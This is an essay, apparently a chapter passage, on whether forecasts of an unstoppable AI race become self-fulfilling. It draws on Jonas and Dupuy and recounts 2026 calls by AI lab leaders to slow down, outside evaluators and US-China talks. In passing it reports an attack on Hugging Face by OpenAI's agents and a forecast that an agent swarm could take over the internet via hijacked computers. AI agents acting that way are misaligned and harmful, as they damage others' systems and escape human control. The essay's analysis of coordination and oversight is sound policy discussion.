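The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended such forecasts in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought technology had become powerful enough to destroy the conditions of human life, and that nobody could foresee its long-term effects with much confidence. Where a hopeful and a gloomy forecast are both plausible, he wanted people to give more weight to the gloomy one. He thought people could gamble with their own savings but had no right to gamble with the existence of humanity. He also thought fear was instructive, because people often learn what they value by imagining its loss.

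Jonas expected people to mock prophets of doom when the doom didn't arrive. He thought this unjust, since such prophets speak to avert what they describe, and wrote that "to have been wrong may be their merit". But a prophecy can also fail because it was mistaken. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little failed. The repairs prevented some failures, but Italy had prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious problems, so part of the money was probably wasted.

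The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland have a better claim to the merit Jonas described. In 1974 they warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. From 1987 governments agreed by treaty to cut the gases and later to ban them. Scientists have since measured a fall in these gases in the air and can calculate how much ozone would have been lost without the treaty.

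Jonas's rule is less helpful when both choices risk disaster. Someone who fears that a dictatorship will build superintelligence first and rule forever can claim the same priority for that fear as someone who fears losing control of superintelligence. The rule also covers only half of a Moloch-style argument, the warning that a race would be ruinous. The other half, the forecast that rivals will race, can encourage them to race, and it prevents the race only if it reaches someone who can change the payoffs, such as a parliament with power over all the companies.

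### Dupuy's problem

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed Jonas's idea in a 2002 book, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*. His name for the approach is usually translated as "enlightened doomsaying". He thought people carry on as before mainly because they don't really believe a disaster will happen, even when they know it is likely. He therefore proposed that they think of the disaster as a fixed part of the future and work back from it to what they should do now.

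Dupuy saw the problem this creates. A warning has to be believed to work, but if it works, its forecast turns out to be false. Anyone who expects it to work then has a reason not to believe it. One of his examples is the prophet Jonah, who tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. Another is the philosopher Günther Anders's story about Noah. Tired of being ignored, Noah dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for tomorrow's dead, meaning them. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that Noah's prediction will turn out to be false.

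Suppose a flood disaster has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody prepares, and people prepare more when the forecast is worse. Each percentage point in the announced figure lowers the real chance by half a point. Announcing 60 per cent would then lower the real chance to 30 per cent, making the forecast inaccurate.

| Announced chance of disaster | Real chance after people respond |
|---|---|
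| 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose a coordination failure has a 60 per cent chance of happening before a forecaster speaks. If she announces that figure, people act to prevent the failure and her forecast becomes wrong. But if she announces 40 per cent, they do just enough to reduce the chance to 40 per cent, so her forecast is correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will remain correct after it is announced whenever people respond smoothly to what they hear.

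The accurate forecast leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster and the greatly exaggerated one leaves 10 per cent, so a forecaster who cares about the town has a reason to lie. An accurate forecast may also be impossible if people don't adjust their preparations gradually. For example, if they prepare fully for any forecast above 50 per cent and do nothing otherwise, the real chance will be 10 per cent after a high forecast and 60 per cent after a low one.

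Dupuy's solution was to always allow for a small chance that the disaster would happen by accident. He thought nuclear deterrence had worked this way, because the great powers kept the peace only while nuclear war remained possible. He admitted that this involved a trick, since people must act as if the disaster were fated while remembering that they alone would cause it.

A conditional forecast, such as "60 per cent if nobody prepares, 10 per cent if everybody does", avoids the problem more simply because it stays true whatever people do after hearing it. Dupuy would answer that people hear the second figure and relax. That may sometimes happen, but a forecaster who exaggerates will find it harder to get people to listen the next time.

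Enlightened doomsaying is also riskier for a race than for Noah's flood, because companies can help to cause a race by believing in it. Dupuy's method therefore works best where the danger does not depend on what people expect of one another. A Moloch-style writer who copies it takes the risk that the fatalism objection describes.

### Asking for a way to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also described a multipolar trap, in which every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government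 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing everyone.

The signatories asked for help because they were pessimistic about what one company would do alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An OpenAI researcher who wanted to slow down could now see that people at Google and Meta shared her worry, and that they could see her name too. But the statement did not make it common knowledge that any company would slow down, which is what a rival in a stag hunt most needs to know.

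Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on 12 September. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the idea "made little sense" because he did not see what researchers would do with the time. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compared studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had earlier objected that a pause would be useless, not that it was impossible, so his objection was not fatalistic.

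He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved equally badly might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps.

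1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would need the government's help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

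According to The Indian Express, the third step could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and might end with a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, and thought a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate later. Chinese officials may disagree, since an offer of talks from a rival trying to pull further ahead is unlikely to reassure them.

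### Nine hours of agreement

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and connected it with his own proposal for a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. In Business Standard's account of the three replies, only Altman's included a specific new commitment.

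Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not be the one to decide. He accepted that Amodei is sincere but pointed out that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them. He expected Anthropic's evaluators either to depend on the company's money or to earn so much less than its staff that they would end up applying for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He still rejected fatalism, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation can change what companies find profitable.

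Connor Martin, a former Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was more doubtful that companies would restrain themselves at all. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI saw their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. But Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing safety, which was a more costly signal than agreeing with an essay.

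Martin also noticed "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. He thought this explained why the executives talked about pacing rather than an indefinite pause. If he is right, fatalism narrowed the remedies they would consider but did not stop them from acting.

In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An editorial in the Indian newspaper Financial Express (2026) argued that no participant wanted to go first and concluded that the AI race "may be impossible to stop". But it used this to argue for compulsory testing and rules on reporting serious failures, since companies could not be "racers, rule-makers, and referees" at once. A reader who came away discouraged about a pause could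 still have campaigned for those measures.

### What had changed by December

| Step | In September | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic made the promise and OpenAI matched it | Both companies had let evaluators in, with less access than critics expected |
| Limits shared by companies in democracies | The heads of four leading labs supported the idea | The companies had signed a voluntary accord, but there was no shared speed limit and no new law |
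| Agreement with China | The White House announced a dialogue that would meet by November | Trump and Xi had agreed aloud on human control of military AI, and Trump had promised "joint guardrails" |

Anthropic kept its promise at least in part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this and thought the assessors were well chosen, but judged that the agreements fell short of what Altman had pledged in September. He later wrote that Anthropic, too, had not given the full access it promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect. This gives some support to Karpf, who had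 expected companies to revise promises that became inconvenient.

Karpf's fear that evaluators would end up serving the company has less support so far. On 5 November METR published an assessment that was awkward for Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive had been asking everyone to slow down. METR had begun this work before the September promise, under a separate arrangement.

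Anthropic did slow down a little. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on the next one. He insisted that no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so this may have been more than its own policy required. But six weeks is not much for a company moving at twice its previous speed, because even if all progress stopped during those weeks, it would still do in one year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old speed.

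None of the slowdowns that the companies had announced by then was a response to a rival's promise to slow down. Amodei called his measures experiments, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports, and did not make them depend on what anyone else did. He also asked for a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic was waiting voluntarily. A conditional cooperator, who will do a little alone and much more if everybody has to, would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted credit for asking and did not expect Congress to act.

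Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that eleven weeks after the first essay Congress had passed no new laws and there was no real enforcement. David Sacks, now a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford the rules and start-ups could not. Amodei had proposed that the law apply only to the leading developers, which answers part of the complaint. The article also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

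The talks with China produced few commitments. In September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

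Trump did change his tone. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters after the trip, and he announced that he and Xi would establish joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would start. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. By December both leaders had publicly said they wanted limits, but neither had accepted one that could be verified.

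### The warnings and the incidents

Writers who credit these changes to the warnings have to account for the summer's security incidents, which frightened the same people at the same time.

Some of the slowing came before the September essay. OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic had also paused some of its work by the start of September. These decisions were reactions to incidents and test results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

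The 2023 public letter calling for a six-month pause is a useful comparison because no similar incident had preceded it. Thousands of people signed it, but the companies kept training larger models. AI had changed a great deal by 2026, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a warning alone achieves little while the danger is still hypothetical.

The warnings had the clearest effect on what the companies promised. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a reason to improve its security, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised to give outsiders access, or why Altman did so within hours of Amodei's essay. The July statement also seems to have led to the essay. When Anthropic explained its changes in pace at the end of August, it mentioned that senior staff had signed the statement and said it would soon explain how it would contribute. The incidents probably created the alarm, and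 the warnings gave rivals a specific measure they could all adopt.

There are other possible explanations for the change of tone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned a few days before the essay, warning that companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. The Financial Express editorial mentioned debt, since the five largest data-centre companies had issued about $170 billion of it so far in 2026, compared with around $35 billion a year between 2020 and 2024. Its writer thought it would be premature to blame the debt, but a company under financial strain has less to lose by slowing down.

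Amodei's twelve-month forecast will raise the question of Jonas's alarmists by September 2027, when it expires. If no swarm of AI agents has taken over the internet by then, critics will say that he exaggerated and supporters will say that the precautions worked. Evaluators could help settle the dispute by testing that year's models without their safeguards in a sealed environment. If the models could not carry out such an attack, or showed no tendency to, he was probably wrong. If they carried one out in the test, the safeguards deserve some of the credit.

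### Whether to publish bad news

Sometimes a true statement causes the harm it describes. In September 2007 the BBC reported, correctly, that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers queued the next day and withdrew about £1 billion. The queues ended after the government guaranteed customers' deposits three days later. If the government had announced the guarantee when the news broke, there might have been no run.

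This is a good argument for first telling the people who can fix a problem, if they are few and can act within days. It rarely applies to an AI race. Laws and treaties take months or years and need the support of voters, who cannot demand a remedy for a problem they have not been told about. The July signatories could hardly have asked for ways to slow everyone down without admitting that no company would do it alone.

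Silence would not build much trust between the companies either, since they can see much of what their rivals are doing. Commentators caught hiding bad news will also have less influence when they report good news.

METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was moving twice as fast, a true and discouraging finding that gave rivals a reason to hurry and legislators a reason to act. METR published the conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details might give others a roadmap for going faster, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. Publishing the finding without those details is a reasonable compromise, as long as the evaluator, not the company, decides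 what the finding is. The compromise was much more credible because METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them.

Forecasters should be more reluctant to publish discouraging forecasts they cannot support. The forecast of a missile gap was discouraging and false. Many writers who say the race cannot be stopped think they are telling an unwelcome truth, but they have good evidence only that no company will stop while its rivals continue.

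### Keeping the warning without the fatalism

A writer can keep a warning from turning into fatalism by naming the condition it depends on, the means of changing that condition and a case in which people changed something similar. "Nobody can stop the AI race" includes none of these. A better version might be: "AI companies will go on racing as long as none of them can check whether the others have slowed down. Inspectors with legal powers could check. Foreign observers did this on whaling ships from 1972, although the whaling countries took 26 years to agree to it." The second version is still gloomy, and a reader may well conclude that 26 years is too long, but she can see from it what to work on.

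Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the July statement that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The word "unilaterally" keeps this from being fatalistic because it limits the claim to what each would do alone, and he went on to say that people must coordinate to slow the race down. The Financial Express editorial included the same condition, but a reader who remembers only its last line will remember a race that may be impossible to stop.

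In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", which is the fatalism objection. Yet he also wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage that was "both turbulent and inevitable". Like Alexander in 2014 and Altman in 2015, he treated the arrival of powerful AI as settled and only its consequences as open.

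Amodei still opposed a full pause in November, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted him to answer a request from Scott Alexander to say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party joined it, or would oppose one even then. Amodei would act the same way in either case while nobody else is pausing, so rivals cannot tell which position he holds unless he explains. If several company heads said publicly that they would support a pause that everyone joined, each would learn how many of the others were willing.

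Encouraging language needs the same scrutiny as gloomy language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because people's choices change the odds. That is a good answer to a fatalist. But Mowshowitz complained that Amodei mostly asserted, rather than argued, that the right choices could make the risks very small. That belief is convenient for someone whose company builds AI, and readers who accept it without evidence may stop pressing for the laws Amodei is asking for.

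Past successes can mislead in a similar way. The ozone treaty worked partly because a few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes, and a writer who cites it should say so. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested a comparison with airlines, which compete for passengers but crash very rarely and are judged by that record. The example is useful because it shows that an industry can stay safe while competing hard, but regulators could learn from each crash and require every airline to make the same repairs. Experiments on climate messages also found that news of progress can make people less motivated, so it is safer to describe what people had to do to succeed than to suggest that things are already improving.

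A writer who looks for a way to change the condition and finds none should say what they considered and why it failed, so that someone who knows about satellites, treaties, or chip factories can tell them what they missed.
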